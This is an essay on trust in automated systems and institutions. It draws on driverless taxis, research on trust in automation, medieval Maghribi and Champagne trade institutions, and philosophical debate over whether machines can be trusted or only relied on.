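# Trust in people, institutions and machines: why trust in automated and autonomous systems is hard to engineer

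## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies how people come to depend on machines whose workings they cannot check, and why they often depend on them too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that the field still relies on, recounts how the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in the 1970s that trust might shape how people deal with machines as it shapes how they deal with each other. Researchers have since borrowed most of their terms from work on trust between people. Two taxi rides show what these terms mean and why they sometimes do not fit machines.

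The first taxi, in an English town, has a driver the passenger has never met. The driver holds a licence, and the local authority that issued it had to judge the driver "fit and proper". The Department for Transport's *Statutory taxi and private hire vehicle standards* suggest that the officials who decide ask themselves whether they would let someone they care for travel alone with this driver at any time of day or night. An official who is only 50/50 on the answer should refuse the licence. The second taxi is driven by software, and the driver's seat is empty.

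Self-driving taxis already operate in many American cities, according to the Associated Press in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). In London, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car, who must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives, as Popa reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). A permit scheme for trials without a driver opened in May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage.

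Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The passenger is the trustor, and the trustee is the driver in one taxi and the car in the other. Reliance is behaviour. The passenger relies on the trustee when she gets in and acts on the assumption that the ride will go as it should, whatever she feels about it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the trustee that would justify her trust, such as the driver's skill and decency or the soundness of the car's brakes and software.

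Each of these can occur without the others, but most rides involve all of them, which is probably why people use one word for them in everyday speech.

A passenger who thinks driverless cars are dangerous may still take one late at night if nothing else is coming. This is reliance without trust, which is common with other technology too. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of people who accept a privacy policy in order to use an app, knowing that the company may sell their data. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the same pattern when they interviewed eight graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students used AI tools heavily even though they thought the tools were prone to error. One, who called AI "terrible at math", said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM,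 AI is my only option". The same students showed trust without reliance towards their teaching assistants, whom they trusted but avoided asking for help because they feared looking incompetent. These cases are enough to show that trust and reliance can occur without each other, but eight people describing their own habits cannot show how widespread this is.

People can also trust someone who does not deserve it. The Department for Transport extrapolated from police data for Greater Manchester and Merseyside and estimated that 623 sexual assaults by taxi and private hire drivers are reported in England each year, with many more presumably unreported. Most of the passengers assaulted probably trusted the driver, or at least the licence, when they got into the car.

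The opposite error is to withhold trust from something that has earned it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Public unease about driverless cars may or may not be an error of this sort, because surveys measure people's attitudes and not the safety of the cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons are uneasy about them, the highest share in the countries surveyed. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with the vehicles, yet tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. These views are compatible because the belief is about the future, but someone who holds both may stay uneasy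 for some time after the cars have become safe.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

Management researchers mostly start from a different definition. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. The trustor takes a risk only by acting on that willingness. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. This perceived risk excludes everything to do with the trustee. For the taxi passenger, it would include the icy road and the flight she must not miss, while her opinion of the driver counts under trust. The outcome of the ride then changes her opinion of the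 driver for next time.

Mayer and colleagues divide that opinion into three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a domain and does not transfer to others, so a fine driver may be a poor judge of which hospital to head for. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a driver who overcharges every tourist is consistent. To show that the three can vary separately, Mayer and colleagues describe a potential mentor at work who has known ability and integrity but no special attachment to the junior employee. The employee might reasonably hesitate to confess a mistake, because the mentor could well use the information for the company's good and at the employee's expense. People also differ in their general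 propensity to trust, which matters most when they know nothing yet about the trustee.

Under this definition, neither predictability nor cooperation under threat amounts to trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings him bad news. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Mayer and colleagues argue that she then perceives little risk and so has little need of trust. This makes the first taxi an awkward case. A passenger who feels safe only because the authority could take away the driver's licence is not, on this view, trusting the driver. She may be trusting the authority, but Mayer and colleagues leave trust in a social system outside their model.

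The second taxi, which has no driver, is a harder case still. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. They limit their definition to a party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". It is unclear whether an empty car is more like a driver or more like the weather, though the definition could cover a passenger who perceives the car as having volition. Philosophers who deny that machines can be trusted usually argue that a machine is incapable of betrayal.

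Lee and See get around the difficulty by translating the three factors into terms that suit automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as they intended. The last translation fits least well, because loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, and automation has no intentions from which they could come. Lee and See answer that automation "embodies the intentionality of the designers". On this view, a passenger who wonders about the goodwill of a driverless car is wondering about the company that made it.

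People seem to judge machines by factors similar to those Mayer and colleagues proposed. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) analysed the structure of people's trust in systems that produce text and images, and found four dimensions: competence, benevolence combined with integrity, emotional trust, and perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues had treated benevolence and integrity as separate factors. Findings like these are about the trustor, so people's ratings of a chatbot's benevolence are not evidence that it has any.

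### From belief to behaviour

Trust can be defined as an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See define it as an attitude, using a framework from social psychology by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, a passenger who believes that driverless taxis rarely crash may come to feel that one would get her home safely. That feeling is trust. Her decision to take one tonight is an intention, and taking it is reliance.

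Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. Whether a person who trusts a system intends to rely on it also depends on her workload, the effort of using the system, the perceived risk and her confidence in her own abilities. Practical obstacles, such as having no time to switch the automation on, can then stop her from acting on that intention. Trust can still have a strong influence. In one laboratory study that Lee and See cite, an equation for how trust changes over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on an automatic controller. But operators who trusted themselves more than the controller tended to take over by hand, while those with little confidence in themselves tended to leave it running. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

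The link between trust and reliance may also depend on the kind of trustee. In an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed an automatic controller would take over and others believed a human operator would, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was a better predictor of delegation when participants thought they were delegating to a machine. When they thought the operator was human, delegation depended partly on how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine.

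The choice of definition matters when measuring trust. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in the spring of 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the period they were asked about, and most were sceptical of its safety. If trust is behaviour, about one resident in twenty trusts driverless taxis. That count includes anyone who rode reluctantly because no other car was available, and leaves out everyone who would happily ride but owns a car or lives where the service does not run. Lee and See object to defining trust as intention or behaviour because this mixes the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that moves people to act. Their objection seems right, but if trust is an attitude, it is hard to observe except by asking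 people, and their answers are only a rough guide to what they will do.

The two definitions are closely related. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) points out that Lee and See's "trust" is roughly what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, and that in both accounts people weigh it against perceived risk to reach a decision. A driver may express the attitude by saying that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, yet show by staying on her usual road that she doesn't intend to rely on it.

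Wisniewski and colleagues disagree with Lee and See about what makes trust appropriate. For Lee and See, trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. For Wisniewski and colleagues, it is appropriate when a person decides to use the system in the cases where she should. Suppose an outdated navigation system proposes a detour that is likely to be worse than the motorway. The driver judges the system's quality correctly but underrates her own sense of the traffic, so she takes the detour. Her trust is accurate, but her decision is a mistake that more information about the navigation system would not have corrected.

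Designers who want to change behaviour face the same problem. Pal and colleagues argue that if students use AI tools because they are private and always available, making the tools more accurate or more explainable may do little to curb overuse. A high trust score can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Partly for such reasons, researchers who study AI-assisted decisions increasingly measure reliance itself, case by case.

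### Automation and autonomy

Most of the experiments behind these ideas used automation in a fairly narrow sense, meaning technology that carries out a defined function in a way fixed beforehand. The standard example is an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set altitude. An autonomous system can choose its own steps toward a goal in conditions that its designers did not list. A driverless taxi, for example, may find a delivery van across its lane and a cyclist coming the other way, and have to work out how to get past. Devitt similarly describes automated systems as largely deterministic and autonomous ones as learning and adapting, which makes their actions harder to predict over time. The difference is one of degree, and a single car can combine cruise control, which is automated, with route planning through roadworks, which is more autonomous.

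The distinction between automation and autonomy matters for the definitions because Lee and See wrote in 2004 that automation did not show "truly autonomous behavior". Their purpose factor depends on designers knowing what the machine is meant to do. The more a system chooses for itself, the less a passenger can infer from its designers' intentions.

### What it could mean to mechanise trust

Engineers who set out to mechanise trust may be doing any of three quite different jobs.

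One job is to make a machine deserve trust. This means improving the trustee, and engineers can test whether they have succeeded without asking passengers how they feel. One of Devitt's examples is redundancy. The Space Shuttle's designers expected computers to fail, so they ran four identical ones as a redundant set. She also counts adaptability as a higher kind of reliability, like that of a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche even though it has never encountered one before. For a driverless taxi, this job covers the sensors, software and spare braking system, and arguably the honesty of the company that maintains them.

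Another goal is to make people's trust accurate. The car may stay the same while the passenger's opinion of it changes, for example through training or a screen that shows which pedestrians the car has detected. Success can mean less trust, as when the screen reveals that the car keeps missing cyclists and passengers stop riding in it.

The remaining job is to replace trust between people with computation. Devitt describes networks of wireless sensors in which each device checks whether its neighbours are reporting their locations accurately, and an algorithm turns these checks into a reputation. A taxi app similarly turns the opinions of earlier passengers into a star rating for the driver. The passenger still has to trust a human driver, and the computer replaces only the acquaintances or licensing office that used to vouch for him.

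Success at one of these three jobs does not guarantee success at another. A company could build a driverless taxi much safer than the average minicab, and most Londoners might still be uneasy about riding in it. A rating system could rank every driver in the city correctly without making any of them drive better. An advertising campaign that fills the cars with passengers does none of the three jobs, because it would work just as well for dangerous cars as for safe ones.

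## How institutions let strangers trust one another

Institutional trust is trust in a stranger that rests on rules, roles, records and sanctions instead of personal acquaintance. A taxi passenger, for example, may trust the authority that licensed her driver. Mayer and colleagues left this kind of trust out of their model, but sociologists have written about it since the 1960s. Institutional trust lets people deal with far more strangers than they could get to know, but it also leaves them vulnerable to whoever runs the institution.

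### Personal trust and system trust

In *Trust* (1968), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann started from the fact that other people can act in more ways than anyone could prepare for. Someone who trusts behaves as if only some of these possibilities were real, which makes life simple enough to act in. In a small community, people can base trust on what they know of each other's characters, which Luhmann called personal trust. A large society also needs system trust, and his main example was money. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without trusting the customer because he assumes that other people will accept it from him. System trust saves people from starting afresh with every stranger, but they can hardly check whether it is justified, and they assume that someone inside the system is checking.

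In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote about expert systems, the bodies of technical and professional knowledge, such as medicine or aviation, that most people depend on without understanding. Knowles and Richards explain in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that, on his account, trust in these systems grows at what he called access points, where experts and other representatives deal with the public face to face. The representatives' conduct affects how far people trust the system behind them. One of his examples was the cabin crew whose relaxed manner reassures nervous passengers. Knowles and Richards add that representatives have to be seen to follow the institution's rules, and that the rules lose their legitimacy if people break them and go unpunished. Conduct at an access point is weak evidence about the system, though, because a passenger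 learns very little about the engines from a calm steward.

In a 1986 study of the United States between 1840 and 1920, the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three sources of trust: past dealings, shared characteristics such as family or ethnic background, and formal institutions such as professional credentials or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. A taxi passenger might trust a driver because he has taken her to work for years, because he comes from her home village, or because he has a licence. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and business failures separated Americans from familiar partners and mixed people of different backgrounds, so they came to depend more on credentials, regulation and financial intermediaries.

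Russell Hardin, an American political theorist, doubted that most people can trust institutions at all. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he argued that to trust someone is to believe that they have a reason to take one's interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, since the trustee's own interest includes the trustor's. A driver who hopes to take the same passenger to work every morning has such a reason, but one who drops a tourist at the airport may not. On this view the passenger cannot trust the office that licenses drivers, because she does not know what its officials stand to gain or lose. She can only expect it to keep performing as it has. Luhmann would have called that expectation system trust, so the disagreement is partly about words. But Hardin's version has the advantage that it leads us to ask how much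 a stranger must stand to lose before honesty is in his interest, and that question has a precise answer.

### When cheating does not pay

Economists answer this question with a repeated game. Suppose a merchant makes one deal after another, with partners who treat him honestly unless they know him to be a cheat. The condition for honesty uses five quantities:

- T, the temptation, is what he earns from a deal in which he cheats.
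- R, the reward, is what he earns from an honest deal. It is less than T.
- P, the punishment, is what he earns in each later round once people know that he cheated. It is less than R.
- q is the chance that his cheating becomes known.
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to him today of earning 1 in the next round. It is low if he is impatient or may never trade again.

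If he cheats once, he gains T − R immediately. With probability q he then loses R − P in every later round. The next round counts for δ, the one after it for δ², and so on, and these add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ q · [δ/(1 − δ)] · (R − P)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the merchant gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each later round if the cheating becomes known. When cheating always becomes known (q = 1), he stays honest as long as δ is at least 0.5. When q = 0.25, δ has to be at least 0.8. If he cares whether there will be another deal but not when, δ is the probability of another deal, and δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further deals he can expect. He therefore needs to expect at least one more deal if cheating always becomes known, four if it becomes known a quarter of the time, and ten if it becomes known a tenth of the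 time.

A trader's future partners need not be the people he cheated. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proved that honesty can pay even if no two traders ever meet twice, provided that each knows whether the next partner has broken the rules and treats him accordingly. They also proved that if traders never meet again and know nothing about each other's pasts, so that q is zero, all of them will cheat at every opportunity, however patient they are.

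The condition leaves out two difficulties: other merchants may still trade with a cheat if he offers them a good deal, and they may shun honest people by mistake. Two medieval cases, both much disputed, suggest how institutions might deal with these difficulties and how they might fail to.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim west who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by having another Maghribi sell his goods in Palermo, but the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Historians know about these dealings from hundreds of business letters left in a synagogue storeroom, or geniza, in Fustat, where Jews put writings that might contain the name of God instead of throwing them away.

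In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi merchants' agents stayed honest mainly because of their reputation within the group. Members of this coalition, as he called it, hired only other members as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a cheat later traded on his own account and an agent cheated him, the others did not hold it against that agent. A dishonest agent in Palermo therefore risked losing the business of every Maghribi merchant, including those he had never worked for.

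*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses a game-theoretical model to explain why a merchant in Tunisia would turn away a capable agent who had cheated somebody else in Egypt. If everyone expects a known cheat to find no further work, he has little left to lose, so he will cheat in situations where an agent with a clean record would not. A merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, which makes it cheaper to hire someone else. The expectation that others will shun him is therefore enough to make shunning him sensible, even without loyalty among merchants. If merchants expected only the victim and his friends to react, they would not have this reason to shun him. Greif thinks this was closer to the situation among the Genoese traders of the twelfth century, who relied more on courts.

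Greif's best example is probably Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained in his letters that an associate was now ashamed to receive them, and that "in these lands there is no one who will partner up" with him. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, quoted in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If so, the mechanism quickly punished a man who may have been innocent and did little to restore his standing afterwards.

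Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected most of this account. They pointed out that the Maghribis could use both Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many of the traders' dealings were also legal partnerships, with written terms on investments, profits and accounts. Edwards and Ogilvie added that punishment by a whole group requires fast and accurate news, which would have been hard to get from letters carried by ship. In the 2012 version of the article, they concluded that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition. They found a looser network of trusted associates, without clear membership, who relied on both reputation and the law.

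Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's reference to a "court" to mean that his accusers had taken legal action. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. He also counted the legal disputes about agents in the sources his critics cite, and found four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. One of the four appears 13 times in their footnotes under nine different references. His earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reported that legal activity of any kind takes up less than one per cent of the documents' content. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a web page about the controversy, Greif adds that his critics called the legal system the main means of enforcement in 2008, but by 2012 thought the evidence too thin to say how important it was.

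That later position is weaker but harder to refute. The papers people left in a synagogue storeroom are not a systematic record, and a court may hear few cases because people fear it. The letters are fairly good evidence that news of misconduct travelled and that people lost business as a result, even with merchants they had not wronged. They are much weaker evidence that reputation would have been enough without courts, and Greif says he never claimed the Maghribis did without them. He thinks courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public and helping to define it.

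### The law merchant

Tracking reputations by letter becomes harder as trade grows, because each trader has to follow the conduct of more people. Milgrom and colleagues proposed that medieval Europe solved this problem with the law merchant, a body of commercial rules applied by private judges. Their example was the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from Flanders and Italy exchanged cloth for spices. A judge there could do little to a merchant who had already gone home, so it is not obvious why anyone would have obeyed him.

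In their model, two traders about to make a deal each pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If either has one, or has not paid for the enquiry, there is no honest deal. Otherwise they trade. If one then cheats, the other can complain to the judge, at some further cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment and reports it to everyone who asks.

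This system depends on a rule that the judge hears complaints only from traders who enquired about their partner first. Without the rule, each trader would be tempted to save the enquiry fee, because checking up on a partner deters cheating in general and so protects other traders more than oneself. Under the rule, a trader who skips the enquiry has no remedy, and his partner knows this and cheats him.

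The damages have to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make it worthwhile for the victim to complain, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose all his future trade. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, an honest deal earns 1 and cheating earns 7. An enquiry costs a third, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his extra gain. Refusing to pay would lose him later trade worth (1 − 1/3) × 9, which is also 6, so he has no reason to refuse. The victim receives 3, just enough to cover the complaint. Honest trade survives in this example even though the judge cannot force the cheat to pay.

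It is doubtful that the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges there. The fair-wardens who heard merchants' cases were officials of the count of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The count also ran four levels of ordinary courts, and towns and religious houses competed with them for merchants' cases. If a debtor had left Champagne, the wardens could write to ask his town's authorities to make him pay. If at least three letters brought no result, they could threaten to ban all the town's merchants from the fairs.

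Milgrom and colleagues had called their model a stylisation and acknowledged that the people who ran the fairs controlled entry and locked up merchants they caught cheating. They also suggested that states eventually took over because a court that can seize a cheat's property saves every trader from paying for an enquiry before every deal. Their argument still proves that a record and a boycott could be enough, but the fairs are poor evidence that they ever were.

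### Who guards the guardians

A judge who keeps the only record of who has cheated can easily abuse it. Susan Shapiro, an American sociologist who had studied securities fraud, examined this problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People who cannot watch those who act for them rely on what she called guardians of trust, such as auditors, licensing boards, regulators and insurers. But people cannot watch the guardians either, and appointing a supervisor for the guardians raises the same problem with the supervisor. The communication researcher Mike Schäfer, quoted in the University of Sydney's *Time for Trust?*, makes a similar point about trust in science. Most people learn about science through intermediaries such as the media, and then have to decide whether to trust the intermediaries as well.

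Milgrom and colleagues showed that an honest trader can do better by refusing to bribe a judge who threatens to report a false judgment against him. If the trader expects that paying once will lead to further demands, his good name is worth nothing to him after the first payment, and a judge whose threats fail only loses his fee. But this protection needs stronger incentives than honest trade under an honest judge does, and those in the example above, which only just sustain honest trade, are too weak. A trader who refuses to pay loses one deal and keeps future trade worth 6. If he instead pays a bribe of less than two thirds, cheats his next partner and never returns, he makes more than 6, because he gets 7 minus the bribe and the enquiry fee of one third. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder still to stop a judge from taking money from real cheats to hide their records, because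 both sides gain from the bribe.

A guardian's self-interest may be the best protection while it lasts. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to the fair at Provins. The count of Champagne wrote to the regent of France demanding compensation for them, because such an injury "tends to nothing less than the ruin of my fairs" (quoted in Edwards and Ogilvie). The fairs brought the count a large income, so he had a reason to care about the safety of moneychangers he had probably never met, which fits Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest.

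In 1285 Champagne passed to the French crown, and King Philip IV had other priorities. When Flanders allied itself with England against him, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair on 2 January 1297 and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Taxes on the five other fairs in the cycle brought in 8,383 livres in 1296, 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310. New taxes had raised the 1296 figure, but the same fairs had yielded 5,800 livres in about 1275, before those taxes existed. Edwards and Ogilvie argue convincingly that the causes other historians have proposed, the growth of the Italian cloth industry or changes in the relative value of gold and silver, came too late to explain so sudden a fall. The courts still existed after 1297, but merchants had lost their protection against the ruler who ran them.

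People who have no guardian they can trust may turn to a worse one. Akiyoshi's *Trust in things* describes how farmers in southern Italy who could not trust the people they traded with had early mafiosi guarantee their sales of produce and livestock with threats of violence. This arrangement was in some sense an institution, and it enforced contracts.

### What an institution does for strangers

Despite the disputes about medieval history, these cases and theories point to six things an institution does when it lets strangers trust each other. Few institutions do all six well.

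Institutions give people a lasting identity. A cheat who can come back under another name earns R again, and the expected loss in the condition above falls to zero. A taxi driver's badge number and a merchant's family name both make this harder. Abūn added his birthplace to his signature while he was in disgrace, which Greif reads as an attempt to remind people that he was one of them. The same identity can expose people to punishment for what others have done, as with the merchants who were arrested at Lagny only because they came from Flanders.

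A shared record raises q, the chance that cheating becomes known, and it doesn't have to contain much. The judge in the law merchant model reports only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, and a taxi app may reduce a driver's whole history to a computed score. But the record has to be accurate, since a trader gains nothing extra from honesty if he is as likely as a cheat to lose his good name. One Maghribi trader accused of withholding money was lucky that people remembered his accuser's history of false claims, which a community leader mentioned to reassure him.

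Institutions also make sure people have a stake to lose, such as a licence, a deposit or the prospect of future trade. In the condition, this stake is R − P multiplied by the number of deals still to come. A stake is a weak deterrent when the gain from a single betrayal is very large, or when someone is about to retire. It also deters only those who mind losing it, which is one reason philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a machine could have one.

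Role norms let strangers know what to expect from each other before anything has gone wrong. In Akiyoshi's example, when someone who looks like a professor walks up to the podium, students assume she is their teacher and rarely ask for proof. They also know roughly what a teacher may and may not do, so they would notice if she tried to sell them insurance. These assumptions save a lot of checking, but impostors take advantage of them.

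No set of rules covers every case, so an institution has to leave people some discretion and give them reasons to use it well. Khallūf ben Mūsā, a Maghribi trader in Palermo, sold another merchant's pepper at a low price and later got a higher price for his own. He shared the gain, though he had no legal duty to do so. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to an unsatisfactory partnership. On either reading, the other merchant was treated fairly in a situation that no contract had provided for. Similarly, a driving examiner sees a candidate deal with a few situations and assumes that she will use her judgment in the rest. Discretion also allows favouritism, because officials who can waive a rule for good reasons can usually misuse that power.

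Finally, institutions offer recourse when trust is misplaced: damages, an appeal, or at least the removal of the person responsible. This lets people risk trusting a stranger without being ruined if they are wrong. Recourse was often slow in the Middle Ages, and a ban from the Champagne fairs could take several years to obtain. It was also least available to people whom the institution itself had harmed. After the French crown confiscated Flemish merchants' goods in 1297, some of the merchants could no longer pay what they owed at the fairs, and the authorities banned them until they paid.

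## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers think trust differs from reliance because someone whose trust is betrayed can have a grievance. If a Maghribi agent in Palermo had lied about the price of a merchant's goods, the merchant in Fustat would have had a grievance against him as well as a loss. These philosophers also think that nobody can have a grievance against a machine. If they are right, engineers can make machines more reliable but can never make one that people can trust, and official guidelines are wrong to call for "trustworthy AI".

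### The argument from betrayal

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which gives them the chance to betray that trust. Depending only on their habits, fears or greed is reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. Customers of a shop that has sold deliberately poisoned food may no longer trust anyone there but have nowhere else to buy groceries. They can still rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits.

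Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction against an expert group of the European Commission, which had proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Trust differs from reliance because a trustee can betray the trustor, whereas something that people merely rely on can only disappoint them.
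- Only an agent that can respond to the fact that someone depends on it can betray anyone.
- Machines cannot respond in this way.
- Therefore people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by examining three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction based on past performance. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. Like Mayer and colleagues, he denies that people trust someone who behaves well only for fear of punishment. He thinks such a person could disappoint them but not betray them. On the affective account, the trustee has to care about the trustor and be moved by her dependence. AI feels nothing, so nothing matters to it. Ryan cites Mariarosaria Taddeo's argument that artificial agents act on criteria from their designers, not on emotions or attitudes of their own. On the normative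 account, the trustee has to be someone it makes sense to blame, and Ryan thinks blaming a machine makes no sense.

His dismissal of the rational account is disputable. Under Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest, a passenger can trust a driver who is honest because he wants her business tomorrow, and many people would call that trust. But this idea doesn't obviously extend to machines, since a driverless taxi has no interest in tomorrow's fare, although the company that runs it does.

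### Trusting a rope

Baier's own test was milder than the one later philosophers took from her. She wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature has ignored the second half of that phrase. A friend who forgets to water your plants has let you down, but "betrayal" would be a strong word for it.

One of Ryan's examples falls into this gap. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a driverless car with a robot chauffeur. He tells it to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and it refuses. Tavani feels that the robot has let him down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan takes this concession as proof that the robot could only be relied on, not trusted. The case is less clear on Baier's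 wording, and settling it would require a reason why only agents can let people down, which Tavani's feelings cannot provide.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one kind of trust doesn't require the trusted thing to be an agent. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope this way is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold, and has a further disposition to brush aside doubts about it. Good evidence can still overcome both dispositions, and she may have thought hard about the rope before she came to trust it.

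A beginner halfway up a wall relies on her rope completely, but if she keeps worrying about it, she doesn't yet trust it. Nguyen describes a training method, devised by Arno Ilgner, in which climbers repeatedly jump off from just above their last anchor point until falling bores them. They already know that modern ropes hardly ever break, but the practice lets them stop thinking about the rope.

Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer take them for granted, and so no longer trusted them. This is only one man's recollection, but it works as a counterexample.

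Nguyen's account also explains why people say that their memory, or the ground in an earthquake, has betrayed them. They had made it part of how they think and move, and it stopped working. Nguyen would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but he would react more sharply if the steering in his car failed. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, supports his account on different grounds. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, she describes a basic form of trust that people need before they can form justified beliefs, and that extends to their senses, to objects and to their surroundings.

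In this sense people can trust machines. A passenger who reads a novel in the back of a driverless taxi trusts it, while one who watches every junction only relies on it. But Ryan could accept this and keep most of his conclusion, because Nguyen himself says that trust in agents is a separate form of trust and that he isn't trying to make objects a proper target of moral criticism. A person can feel betrayed by a rope without having been wronged by it. The comparison with ropes also has a practical limit, because a company can change a car's software overnight, and a passenger who has stopped asking questions probably won't notice.

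### Expectations without goodwill

Some philosophers accept that trust involves more than prediction but deny that the trustee has to care about anyone. Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed that to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it.

Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, applied Hawley's idea to machines. They argue that whenever people trust an AI system, they trust it to keep to a contract, meaning a statement of what it should do, and that any discussion of such trust has to make the contract explicit. Accuracy is only one possible term of the contract. This requirement is useful because a hospital that says it trusts a diagnostic system then has to say whether it trusts the system to find tumours,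 to find them equally well in all patients, or to do something else.

It is less clear that the result is trust. *Trust in AI* (2022) calculates contractual trust as the subjective probability, given evidence about a model's behaviour, that the model will meet a contract. One could calculate the same probability for a bookshelf labelled as holding 30 kilograms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that someone can believe a system will keep to its contract whether or not it is trustworthy. In Hawley's version, the trustee makes the commitment, but a diagnostic system hasn't made one, because its developers or the hospital wrote the contract. So contractual trust seems to be either reliance with a written specification or trust in whoever wrote it.

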